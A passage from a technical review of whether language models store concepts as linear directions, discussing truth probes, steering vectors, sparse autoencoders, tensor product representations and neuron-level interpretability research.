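where w_A and w_B are the probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This is the correlation between the two probes' readings on the test texts. It is not surprising that it predicts transfer so well, since w_B was already nearly perfect on those texts and a probe with similar readings must classify them similarly. But the measure also has the property that Yao and colleagues asked for: it stays the same under any invertible redescription of the activations, because the readings do.

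*Extracting Representations in LLMs Robust to Distribution Shifts* similarly splits a concept into one direction shared across contexts and others specific to each context. It applies this method to subject–verb agreement and the detection of harmful prompts. Researchers first described refusal, a model's tendency to decline requests, as one direction and later as several.

### Truth directions during a conversation

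A truth direction can reverse within a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions with both possible answers and fitted a probe to tell factual answers from false ones. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two examples of reversed answers. After this, the probe's readings on new questions reversed.

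One explanation is that the probe had learned which answer the model was supposed to give. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data, so that it had to identify factual answers in both settings. They then put pre-written conversations into the model's context. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness, and in another it promoted the spiritual power of chakras. The probe's readings barely changed for general science questions but reversed for questions on the conversation's topic.

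The model's answers also changed after that conversation. Its accuracy fell from 77.8% to 0% on questions about chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general questions. When two characters argued about whether they were conscious, the readings moved back and forth with the character the model was playing. Science-fiction stories presented as the model's own writing had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play, which fits the results better than a lasting change in what the model knows. On that interpretation, the probe tracks which answer is correct for the current role, and this is normally the true answer.

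The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion one, so tests on small models could miss it. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the directions for other traits, such as assertiveness, also differ with the persona a prompt assigns, and that probes and steering vectors work better for some personas than for others.

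### Before and after further training

Further training can also change a direction. Nabi compared the reasoning–recall direction in Qwen3-0.6B with the one in a public version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The cosine between the two directions averaged 0.453 across layers and fell to 0.17 near the middle of the network. A direction fitted to the retrained model still separated the two groups of texts as well as before, with an AUROC of 1.00.

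A cosine of 0.453 is far above the 0 expected for unrelated directions in 1,024 dimensions, but training doesn't account for all of the gap from 1. Within the original model, the difference-in-means direction and the probe weights had an average cosine of only 0.85, although both separated the groups almost perfectly. With only 400 texts, many different directions can separate the groups that well. Nabi's result is evidence that a concept can stay linearly readable while its fitted direction changes. It isn't evidence that the old direction stops working, because the cosine doesn't measure how well that direction would classify the trained model's activations.

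In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar tested whether directions from ordinary chat models also work in related models trained to reason at length. They studied 11 cognitive biases, such as neglecting base rates. A direction that controlled biased answers in a chat model did not transfer cleanly to its reasoning counterpart.

Ying and colleagues found that training can change how concepts relate. In the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, trained only to predict text, probes trained on other kinds of truth reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying. In the chat versions, the figures were 0.62 and 0.59. Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation between sycophantic lying and other kinds of truth may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but they did not test whether it causes sycophancy.

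### Not linear, or not one concept?

A failed transfer could mean that the concept is not linear, or that one label covers several linear concepts. Lee and colleagues show that even a familiar label can easily cover more than one concept. In one study, "gender" meant the difference between "king" and "queen", while in another it meant gender bias in sentences such as "I asked the nurse a question, and …".

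The evidence on truth provides little support for the first reading. The classifiers that failed on negation in Levinstein and Herrmann's test were nonlinear, so the restriction to linear probes can't have caused that failure. In most of the other cases, a linear probe trained on the new texts worked well, which would be surprising if the information there were not linear. The hardest counting and arithmetic statements are exceptions. A nonlinear probe that transfers where linear ones don't would support the first reading, but neither Poulis and colleagues nor Ying and colleagues looked for one.

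Successful joint training doesn't show that the model has one shared concept either. Suppose a model stores honesty about essays as (1, 0) or (−1, 0) and honesty about money as (0, 1) or (0, −1). A probe for one would read 0 on the other, so transfer would fail completely. But a probe trained on both, with weights (1, 1), would classify both perfectly, even though the model has no general honesty feature. Ying and colleagues consider a similar explanation for their general direction. When they steered Llama 8B on 1,024 factual questions, most dataset-specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers, while the general direction slightly reduced it.

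Changing the label a probe predicts sometimes reveals a linear representation. Lee and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Nanda and colleagues examined a small transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62% to 75% accurate. Accuracy rose to 99% when Nanda and colleagues instead probed for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

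But researchers can always propose new labels after a failure, so the second reading is informative only if the new labels also predict something else. Bürger and colleagues' account of negation implies that affirmative probes should give reversed answers, not random ones, wherever t_P is longer than t_G, and Poulis and colleagues found this in the early layers. The spectrum hypothesis is much more permissive because it allows directions at every level of generality. Almost any pattern of successful and failed transfers would fit it unless researchers specify in advance which kinds of truth share a direction.

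## Whether scaling and adding directions does the same to concepts

Even if researchers found a truth direction that worked on every kind of text, they would still not know what happens when the vector is lengthened or added to another. According to Olah, a longer vector means a more intense version of the same concept, and a sum of two vectors means that both concepts are present. Some small recurrent networks learn a code in which length represents something other than intensity, and steering vectors found by optimisation can make language models violate both conditions. The importance of the steering results depends on whether a model ever produces such vectors itself.

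### Two tokens on one line

A network might have to store two tokens, each either A or B, in an activation with only one entry. It could write A as 1 and B as −1, then add the first token's value to a tenth of the second's.

| Tokens | Activation | Is the second token A? |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 | Yes |
| AB | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | No |
| BA | −1 + 0.1 = −0.9 | Yes |
| BB | −1 − 0.1 = −1.1 | No |

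The answers alternate along the line, so a linear probe, which can set only one threshold, gets at most three of the four right. A nonlinear readout gets all four by reading the first token from the sign of the activation, subtracting that token's 1 or −1, and reading the second token from the sign of the remainder.

Steering still works perfectly in this code. Subtracting 0.2 changes the second token from A to B, whatever the first token is, since it turns 1.1 into 0.9 and −0.9 into −1.1. Subtracting 2 changes the first token from A to B and leaves the second alone. Subtracting 2.2 changes both. Addition behaves as Olah requires. Scaling does not, because the length of the edit determines which token changes rather than how strongly. The second token also shows that a concept can have a constant displacement and respond to a fixed steering vector without being linearly readable.

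### Networks that learn to use length

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues found a version of this code in trained networks. A recurrent network keeps one vector and updates it after every token. In the design they studied, each entry in the vector has a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the entry the new token overwrites. The networks read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 symbols and then had to repeat them in order. When a network starts repeating, all it has of the input is the vector from the last step of reading, so that vector has to hold the whole sequence.

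Csordás and colleagues first looked for a separate linear subspace for each position in the sequence. They trained a rotation of the vector and an assignment of the rotated dimensions to positions, then copied some positions' dimensions from one sequence into another. If the subspaces hold the tokens, the network should repeat the copied tokens at those positions and the original ones elsewhere. They then tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens. Finally, they tested a code based on vector length. They learned one vector for each token and replaced one token with another at a given position by adding the difference between their vectors, multiplied by a factor that depends only on the position.

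The table gives the accuracy of the networks and of each kind of edit, averaged over five training runs. Width is the number of entries in the vector.

| Width | Repeating the sequence | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Edit scaled by position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% |
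| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

At widths 48 and 64, only the edit scaled by position worked. The paper's introduction counts width 128 among the networks with a subspace for each position, but the results support this only at widths of 512 and above. At 128 and 256, pairs did much better than single positions, though the results are not strictly comparable because the test for single positions replaced about half the sequence at once and the test for pairs replaced one token at a time. Csordás and colleagues found that the search for subspaces succeeded in equally small networks that did not receive their own previous outputs as input, so small size alone does not explain why it failed.

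The gates show how the code arises. At width 64, they closed gradually and in unison over the sequence, so each new token entered the vector at a smaller size than the last. At width 1,024, gates for different entries closed sharply at different times, each freezing a part of the vector that held one token. Csordás and colleagues call the small networks' code an onion because one has to peel off the larger, earlier tokens to read the smaller, later ones.

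This is a strong counterexample to the claim that neural networks store everything they use as directions, because ordinary training produced it. It is much weaker evidence about large language models. The onion appeared in narrow networks, and wider ones learned subspaces without any encouragement. A code based on length is also fragile. In the two-token example, an error of 0.15 can flip the second token but has no effect on the first. A language model that stores many features in superposition operates with constant interference between them, which would tend to obscure the inner layers of an onion. This is a reason to expect few such codes in language models, although nobody has shown that there are none.

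### One vector for four tasks

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, looked for counterexamples closer to how people steer large models, using common language models and steering goals. Hewitt found the vectors by gradient descent instead of averaging activations. This method starts with an arbitrary vector, adds it to the activations, measures how likely the model becomes to give the desired responses, and adjusts the vector's entries step by step to make those responses more likely. A penalty discourages unnecessary changes to the model's output probabilities.

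In the first experiment, Hewitt learned a single vector that steered the model towards four different tasks when multiplied by four different numbers. One multiple made the model write with negative sentiment, and the other three each made it perform a different task. If scaling a vector changed the intensity of a concept, those three should have made the text more or less negative instead. In the second experiment, Hewitt learned two vectors that each steered for a different task, but their sum steered for an unrelated third task. If adding vectors combined their concepts, the sum should have produced both of the original behaviours.

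An ordinary network layer can respond to length in this way. Let x be an activation's projection on the steering vector, and let r(t) equal t when t is positive and 0 otherwise, a function that many neural networks apply to their weighted sums. The combination

r(x − 1) − 2r(x − 2) + r(x − 3)

is 0 up to x = 1, rises to 1 at x = 2, falls back to 0 at x = 3 and stays there. A layer could multiply this bump by a vector that triggers one task, and multiply a similar bump around x = 5 by a vector that triggers another. Steering to x = 2 would then produce the first task and steering to x = 5 the second. The same model could still store every concept it reads in a text along a direction, with length as intensity.

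So the experiments are evidence about how later layers process an altered activation, which is how Hewitt describes them. They refute the common inference that a vector that makes a model do something is the direction for that behaviour, and that adding twice as much will give more of the same. If someone tries to control a model by turning a vector up, or by combining vectors that each passed a separate test, the new length or sum may have effects that the earlier tests did not reveal.

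### Does the model ever produce such vectors?

Hewitt anticipates the objection that these vectors are artificial. Gradient descent can adjust thousands of entries to satisfy a few requirements, so the vectors it finds may trigger responses that play no part when the model processes ordinary text. A vector from a sparse autoencoder or a difference in means at least comes from activations the model produced by itself.

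Hewitt sees no reason to call those vectors more natural. The average of many activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is also odd, and it need not resemble any single activation. Vectors found by gradient descent also steer better and damage text quality less. Hewitt asks anyone who relies on naturalness to define it precisely and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples. Hewitt accepts that such a definition may exist.

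One possible rule is to count a steering result only if the steered activation lies close to activations that real text produces. This would probably exclude the four-task vector, but it would also exclude much of the evidence that people cite for linear representations. For example, Anthropic's researchers set the Golden Gate Bridge direction to ten times its normal maximum, and Wurgaft and colleagues found that a straight line from one weekday to another leaves the curve on which the days lie. A defender of the hypothesis who uses this rule to dismiss failed steering experiments has to apply it to the successful ones too.

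A measure from *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) would make the comparison with ordinary text more exact. It applies to two attention heads, the units that make up a transformer's attention layers. Steering adds a multiple of one direction to the earlier head's output, and the measure is the average change in the later head's projection on its own direction, divided by the standard deviation of that projection across texts without steering. A value of 0.5 means that steering moved the later head's projection by half a standard deviation, and a value of 10 means that it pushed the projection far outside its usual range. An intervention with a small value can still be unnatural in some other direction, but one with a large value tells us little about how the head behaves on real text.

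Observations of unaltered activations can support Olah's conditions directly, unlike the steering evidence. Engels and colleagues found that intensity sets the radius of the weekday and month loops, as the scaling condition predicts. Gupta and colleagues found that an excerpt's context mostly shifts all seven weekdays by the same vector, as the addition condition predicts. Hewitt's experiments don't contradict either finding, and Hewitt grants that some directions may be truly linear. The disagreement is over whether these findings justify assuming that an untested concept is linear, and Hewitt has the better case that they don't.

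### Ordinary steering vectors that push the wrong way

Steering vectors computed from averages are less dependable than early demonstrations suggested, though they don't show the extreme behaviour that Hewitt engineered. Most of those demonstrations reported average effects. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) examined the effects on individual inputs, using two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, and 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about a model's personality and behaviour. For each dataset, the steering vector was the average difference between the activations at the answer that shows the behaviour and those at the answer that doesn't.

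They then added the vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 times its length. At each strength, they subtracted the score of the other answer from the score of the answer that shows the behaviour. They fitted a straight line to these seven differences and called its slope steerability. A positive slope means that the vector works as intended, and a negative one means that it has the opposite effect. In several datasets, the slope was negative for almost half the questions. This is easy to miss in an average. If 60% of questions have a slope of 2 and 40% have a slope of −1, the average is still 0.8.

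Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. Each answer was labelled "A" or "B", and some vectors worked much better when the behaviour's answer was "A", while others worked much better when it was "B". A purely linear mixture could produce this. For example, if adding a vector raises the behaviour's answer by 1 and whichever answer is labelled "A" by 1.5, the slope is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 when the behaviour's answer is "A" and 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 when it is "B", so half the questions move the wrong way. But Tan and colleagues had randomised the labels, which should have cancelled any push towards "A" that was the same in every question, so it seems more likely that the vector's effect depends on the label in a more complicated way. The labels explained a large part of the variation in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

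Tan and colleagues also tested the vectors after adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Steerability usually carried over but was lower on average, particularly in Qwen. Transfer was best where the unsteered model already behaved similarly with and without those instructions. This is a drawback for anyone who wants to steer a model towards something it does not normally do.

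### Is non-linearity to blame?

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used 36 of these behaviour datasets and Llama 2 7B Chat to examine what distinguishes reliable steering vectors from unreliable ones. Steering tended to be more reliable when the individual differences between training activations pointed more closely in the direction of their average, and when projections onto the steering direction better separated the activations for the two kinds of answer.

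For example, the differences (1, 1) and (1, −1) average to (1, 0), and each has a cosine of 0.71 with that average. The differences (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1) average to (0.1, 0), and each has a cosine of 0.10 with it. A steering vector along the first axis captures most of what the first pair has in common, but it is almost perpendicular to each difference in the second pair.

Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when the model represents a behaviour non-linearly and a single direction approximates it poorly. The measurements fit that conclusion, but the activation differences would also point in different directions if the dataset mixed several behaviours, each with its own direction, or if topic and wording changed along with the behaviour. Tan and colleagues also left open whether their unsteerable behaviours were non-linear, covered several separate behaviours, or had poor data.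 Isolating non-linearity would require a behaviour that a curved or input-dependent intervention steers reliably but no fixed vector can, given the same data.

Superposition can make steering fail in two further ways, even when every concept is linear. First, *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out that other features that happen to occur alongside a concept in a finite dataset can contaminate the direction estimated for it. Second, even a perfectly estimated direction can have side effects. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) considers three independent concepts that share two dimensions, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular. If the directions are 120° apart, adding a vector of length 1 along one of them lowers the projections on the other two by 0.5 each. *SteeringControl* (2025) is a benchmark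 that tests for such side effects by measuring behaviours that the steering did not target.

Steering can damage a model's other abilities. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a review by researchers who work on steering, reports that the vectors tended to make models perform worse, often much worse, and that many studies either did not measure this or used measures that understate it. The review also recommends looking beyond linear methods.

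It is hard to test with steering whether doubling a vector doubles its effect. Most transformers rescale an activation to a standard size before a layer processes it, so the layer's output depends more on the activation's angle than on its length. Adding (0, 4) to the activation (3, 0) turns it by 53°, while adding (0, 8) turns it by 69°, only 16° more. The effect of steering would therefore level off even in a model that stored intensity as length exactly as Olah describes. Some newer methods keep the activation's length fixed and rotate it towards the steering vector. According to *A geometric account of activation steering through angle*, this steers better than plain addition on several benchmarks, though earlier work had not established that keeping the length exactly constant causes the improvement.

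### Steering towards a task without a visible answer

In the two-token code, one can steer a concept that no linear probe can read. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a similar-sounding result in language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The study concerns function vectors, which make a model perform a task without examples in the prompt. Each vector is the mean last-token activation on prompts with 15 correct examples of a task, minus the mean on prompts with 15 incorrect ones. Adding the vector to the model's activations on a prompt without examples, such as "The opposite of hot is", should make the model give the right answer.

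This worked well for some of the 12 tasks and badly for others. Across six models, accuracy ranged from 85% to 100% for plurals and from 82% to 98% for past tenses, but from 3% to 39% for spelling words backwards and from 5% to 20% for rewriting a sentence with the opposite sentiment. These are the best results over all the layers and strengths that Nadaf tried, so they somewhat overstate how well the method works.

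Nadaf expected function vectors to fail where the model lacked the information needed for the answer. To test for that information, Nadaf used the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion into token scores to an activation from an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. The lens counted as successful if, at some layer, the right answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens in more than 10% of cases. Steering counted as successful if its accuracy exceeded 10%. Of the 72 combinations of task and model, the lens succeeded without steering in only 3, and steering succeeded without the lens in 10. By the published accuracies, both succeeded in 52 and both failed in 7.

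Nadaf takes the 10 cases as a challenge to the assumption that steering works through linearly decodable subspaces. But the logit lens is a single fixed readout, and a probe trained on the same layer might have found the answer along a direction that the final conversion ignores. A simpler possible explanation is that the model has not yet computed "cold" in any form, linear or otherwise, at layer 5, and that the vector makes later layers produce an opposite. Function vectors worked best at layers 2 to 8, whereas right answers became visible only at layers 28 to 32. Nadaf favours a similar reading, because even vectors with over 90% accuracy gave incoherent lists of words when passed through the final conversion. If so, the concept the vector carries is the task, and the relevant test is whether a probe can read the task from the activation, not whether the logit lens can read the answer.

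Function vectors also carried over well to differently worded prompts. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, vectors for antonyms scored 74% on both the original wording and new ones, while those for past tenses fell from 89% to 79% and those for translation into Spanish from 83% to 66%. Transfer was only weakly related to whether the wordings' vectors pointed in similar directions. The correlation between cosine similarity and accuracy lay between −0.20 and 0.13, depending on the model. Braun likewise found that differently worded training prompts gave vectors with distinct directions that steered about equally well. jacob g w, a researcher writing on LessWrong, found several mutually perpendicular steering vectors that produced very similar behaviour.

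Several directions can steer for the same behaviour, just as one direction can steer for several behaviours. The model may still use only one direction for that behaviour. Suppose later layers respond only to the sum of an activation's first two entries. Adding either (1, 0) or (0, 1) raises that sum by 1, so these perpendicular vectors steer equally well, although the model uses a single direction, (1, 1). Their average, (0.5, 0.5), also raises the sum by 1, so it should steer as well as either vector. The average of the perpendicular vectors reported on LessWrong did not steer the model effectively, which is evidence against this explanation in that case and against the assumption that vectors with the same effect can be added without changing that effect.

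## Whether everything in an activation is a sum of directions

Individual directions, such as those for gender or truth, can support only the weak claim. To test the strong claim, which Smith doubted, researchers have to account for whole activations. As an equation, the strong claim is

f(x) = Az(x),

where f(x) is the activation for a text x, each column of the matrix A is one feature's vector, and z(x) lists the features' values, nearly all of them zero.

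Without limits on A and z, any activation satisfies the equation. An activation with 4,096 entries can always be written as a weighted sum of 4,096 perpendicular directions, with most of the weights nonzero. One could also give every text its own direction, so that each activation needs only one. The equation is informative only if there are far fewer features than texts, only a few are active at once, and the model uses them.

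### How many features fit

In February 2026, Garg and colleagues worked out how many dimensions this kind of storage needs. Suppose there are m features, at most k are active at once, and a linear probe must recover each one within a fixed error. They prove that on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough and at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary. If the readout can be any function, older results from compressed sensing show that about k log(m/k) are enough. For a million features with 20 active at once, ignoring constants, about 5,500 dimensions are enough for linear readout and 220 for unrestricted readout.

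The k² comes from interference. If the cosine between any two feature vectors is at most μ, a probe for one feature can pick up as much as μ from each of the k active ones, or kμ in total. To keep this error below ε, μ must be at most about ε/k. Fitting m vectors with cosines that small takes on the order of (log m)/μ² dimensions, which is k²(log m)/ε². A nonlinear readout can search for a small set of features that together explain the entire activation, which keeps their interference from being read as another feature. Garg and colleagues also show that adding a threshold to the probe, as in a neuron, saves few dimensions.

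Because of its constants, their construction guarantees an error below 0.5 only at about 88,000 dimensions, while Llama 2 7B has 4,096. But the guarantee covers every possible combination of 20 features, including those that no text contains. With a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, 20 randomly chosen active features with value 1 typically shift another feature's probe by about 0.07, because positive and negative interference mostly cancel. The 20 features that overlap most with that probe would shift it by more than 1.3, making an absent feature look present. Such combinations cause no errors if they never occur in text.

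The theorem therefore answers the objection that a few thousand dimensions can't hold enough features. The number they can hold depends heavily on k. Setting k² log m equal to 4,096 gives 28,000 features for k = 20 but more than 10¹⁷ for k = 10. Nobody knows the right k for a real model. The theorem assumes that activations have the form Az, so it can't be evidence that they do.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

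A sparse autoencoder estimates A and z from the activations alone. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that replacing the activations at a single layer with a reconstruction from one of the best autoencoders of the time usually made a language model predict text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Bushnaq also warned that an autoencoder could miss half or even 90% of a model's features and increase the prediction error by only a small amount.

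Engels, Riggs Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error vector left after subtracting an autoencoder's reconstruction from the activation. A linear function of the activation predicted about half of this vector and more than 90% of its length. Missing features could explain the predictable half. If an autoencoder has no direction for a feature, the error includes that feature's vector times its value, which a linear function may be able to recover. But an autoencoder that missed no features and just multiplied every activation by 0.9 would also leave a perfectly predictable error.

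The unpredictable half is not necessarily evidence against the strong claim either. An autoencoder computes each feature's value with a weighted sum and a simple nonlinear function, so interference affects it in much the same way as a linear probe. It could fail to recover z even if every activation were exactly Az. Refuting the strong claim would require showing that no sparse sum fits, which is much harder than showing that one training method didn't find one.

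A good reconstruction can be misleading too. Sums of fixed directions can approximate curves, so low error is compatible with both one-dimensional features and features that need small subspaces. Suppose an autoencoder spreads n directions evenly around a circle and uses the nearest one for each point. The largest error is then sin(180°/n) times the radius, which is 38% for 8 directions and 10% for 32. If it can use two neighbouring directions at once, the error is zero. The autoencoder then reproduces the circle but doesn't identify the n directions as parts of one feature, which is why Engels and colleagues had to group them.

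### Do different autoencoders find the same features?

Two autoencoders that differ only in their random starting weights learn partly different directions, and a broad feature in a small autoencoder often splits into narrower ones in a larger one. This seems to count against the idea that a model has a definite list of features, because different autoencoders should then find the same list. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) argues that a definite list could exist anyway.

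They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most k features with non-negative values, that any 2k of the directions are far from linearly dependent, and that texts cover every combination of k features. Under these conditions, they prove that the list of features is unique, in that no other list of the same size describes every activation with k features. They also prove that no list of any size can describe every activation with fewer than k, and that any shorter list needs at least 2k for some texts. In their example, replacing the words "tree" and "sidewalk" with "sidewalktree" saves a word when both are present, but a tree on its own then takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". The condition on combinations is demanding, because features that exclude each other, such as seven separate weekday features at one token, violate it.

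A second theorem covers autoencoders that are too small to hold every feature. It allows some combinations of features to be missing, but requires each feature to sometimes occur without each of the others. With k set correctly, a well-trained autoencoder should find the most common features first and keep them as its size increases. If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the theorem guarantees only on the order of √m features for an autoencoder with m directions, or about 360 for 131,072. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger fraction.

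They tested three consequences on Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama Embed Nemotron 8B, models that turn a whole text into one vector. Their autoencoders had between 512 and 131,072 directions, and they counted two directions as a match if the cosine similarity between them was at least 0.7.

| Prediction | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Common features persist as autoencoders grow | Match 4,096 directions to those in each of five larger autoencoders | 72.6% (Gemini) and 69.4% (Nemotron) matched in all five |
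| Autoencoders trained on different texts share features | Match directions across datasets | 26% to 59% matched, compared with at most 15% for directions of greatest variation |
| Large autoencoders recover both broad and narrow features | Look for word prefixes, places and species at several levels | Average recovery was best at the two largest sizes |

As the autoencoder grew, recovery of the broad feature for words beginning with "a" first fell and then rose, as the theory predicts. The dip disappeared when the smaller autoencoders could use more directions at once, so some of the splitting that others observed may come from setting this limit (k) too low.

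In a space of 3,072 dimensions, two random directions almost never have a cosine of 0.7, so the matches are strong evidence that autoencoders find stable structure, but weaker evidence that it consists of separate features. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45°, so if a small autoencoder had 8 directions around a circle and a larger one had 16, all 8 would have matches, even though the underlying feature is a circle. The theory also predicts that "many" features will match but sets no threshold, so only a very low number of matches would have refuted it. None of the three tests measures how much of each activation remains unexplained. Peng and colleagues tested only embedding models, whose vectors may be organised differently from the residual stream of a model that generates text.

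When one feature is a narrower case of another, even an exact fit doesn't determine their directions. Suppose "animal" has the vector (1, 0), "mammal" has (1, 1), and a text about a mammal has value 1 for both, giving the activation (2, 1). We get the same activation if "animal" has the vector (1, 0) with value 2 and "mammal" has (0, 1) with value 1. Both descriptions use the same number of features, and each feature is active on the same texts. Reconstruction alone therefore can't show whether "mammal" is perpendicular to "animal", which Park and colleagues tried to determine from the output vectors.

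An exact sum can also omit features the model uses. Suppose a model stores stripes along (1, 0) and being a cat along (0, 1), so that a tiger is (1, 1), a zebra (1, 0) and a house cat (0, 1). A later layer can identify tigers by adding the two entries and checking whether the result exceeds 1.5. "Is a tiger" is then a feature with its own direction, but adding a vector for it to the sum would count the same information twice. All three features can be read linearly, but the activation is a sum of only two. The strong claim about features is therefore weaker than the claim that a single list of directions both rebuilds every activation and includes every feature the model uses.

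### Who chased whom

A plain sum of word vectors doesn't record order. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same three words, so their sums are identical. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether networks solve this problem with a tensor product representation, a scheme that Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990. Each element of a structure has a vector f, and each position, or role, has a vector r. The tensor product f ⊗ r multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. The representation of the whole structure is

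W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b,

where the matrix W and the vector b reshape the result.

For example, let "cats" be (1, 2), "dogs" be (3, 1), the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role be (0, 1). If we ignore the verb and the reshaping, cats as subject gives (1, 2, 0, 0) and dogs as object gives (0, 0, 3, 1). Their sum, (1, 2, 3, 1), represents "cats chase dogs", while "dogs chase cats" is (3, 1, 1, 2). Adding the word vectors without roles would give (4, 3) for both sentences.

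McCoy and colleagues fitted such an equation to a network's activations, then replaced the activations with the equation's output. This left behaviour largely unchanged in small networks that manipulate lists and in seven language models, including Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 8B. They studied OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B most closely, on arithmetic, logic, code and language. They could also edit structures. When they moved "clever" from the subject to the object in the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the network behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

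These representations are still sums of vectors, apart from the constant b. Giving "cats as subject" and "cats as object" a column each would preserve the equation f(x) = Az(x), but 10,000 words and 20 roles would then need 200,000 unrelated vectors, whereas the tensor product builds them all from 10,020. McCoy and colleagues fitted their equation to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and the equation still worked on sentences where "scientist" was the subject. If each pair had its own unrelated vector, the vector for "scientist as subject" could not have been worked out from the other sentences.

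So the strong claim can be mathematically true but miss how the model organises its features. A sparse autoencoder might find many of the word–role pairs without revealing that they follow a common rule. Role binding also limits what a single concept direction can do. In the example, changing the subject from cats to dogs adds (2, −1, 0, 0), while making the same change to the object adds (0, 0, 2, −1). These displacements are perpendicular, so a steering vector computed from subjects would not change the object, even though each role stores the word linearly.

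### Are single neurons the features?

All these methods require researchers to discover the directions that represent features. The obvious alternative is to use neurons, the hidden units of a multi-layer perceptron, as features. In most designs, the layer computes one number per neuron, multiplies it by that neuron's fixed output vector and adds the results to the residual stream. The layer's output is therefore a sum of directions, with no reconstruction error. Researchers had largely given up on neurons as features because many respond to unrelated inputs, a property called polysemanticity. In a 2023 article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers described a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, and suggested superposition as a possible cause.

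*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata had helped find the best-known example, an image model that seemed to spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. On re-examination, no later neuron used that combination. The paper also reported preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3 32B. A neuron's positive and negative activations are its two poles, and each can have its own job. About 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related ones, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata thinks much apparent polysemanticity is a neuron's job expanding by association during training. For example, one neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

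These percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. In a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University says that the essay amounts to little more than a hunch. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has since added measurements. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neurons in the expert layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only a few of its many perceptrons, raised the prediction error by only 2.9%. Short written descriptions of neurons distinguished texts that activated them from random texts with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

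Part of the disagreement is about whether to judge a neuron by what activates it or by what it adds to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes "John" for two unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases the paper sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. It also found that neurons' output vectors keep roughly the same meaning across most layers, which supports treating them as directions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the compatible result that neurons form as sparse a set of features as a sparse autoencoder's.

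Models may still use superposition even if most neurons represent a single feature. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity, which can occur without it. In a layer with two neurons, features along (1, 1) and (1, −1) make both neurons polysemantic, but two features fit in two dimensions without superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition-like compression in the residual stream, where it is needed much more, but not among the neurons. Gemma 3 27B, for example, has about 1.3 million neurons and only 5,376 entries in its residual stream, so most of the neurons' output vectors must overlap. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, point out that such overlap would link unrelated features through the weights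 even if researchers had a perfect list of features.

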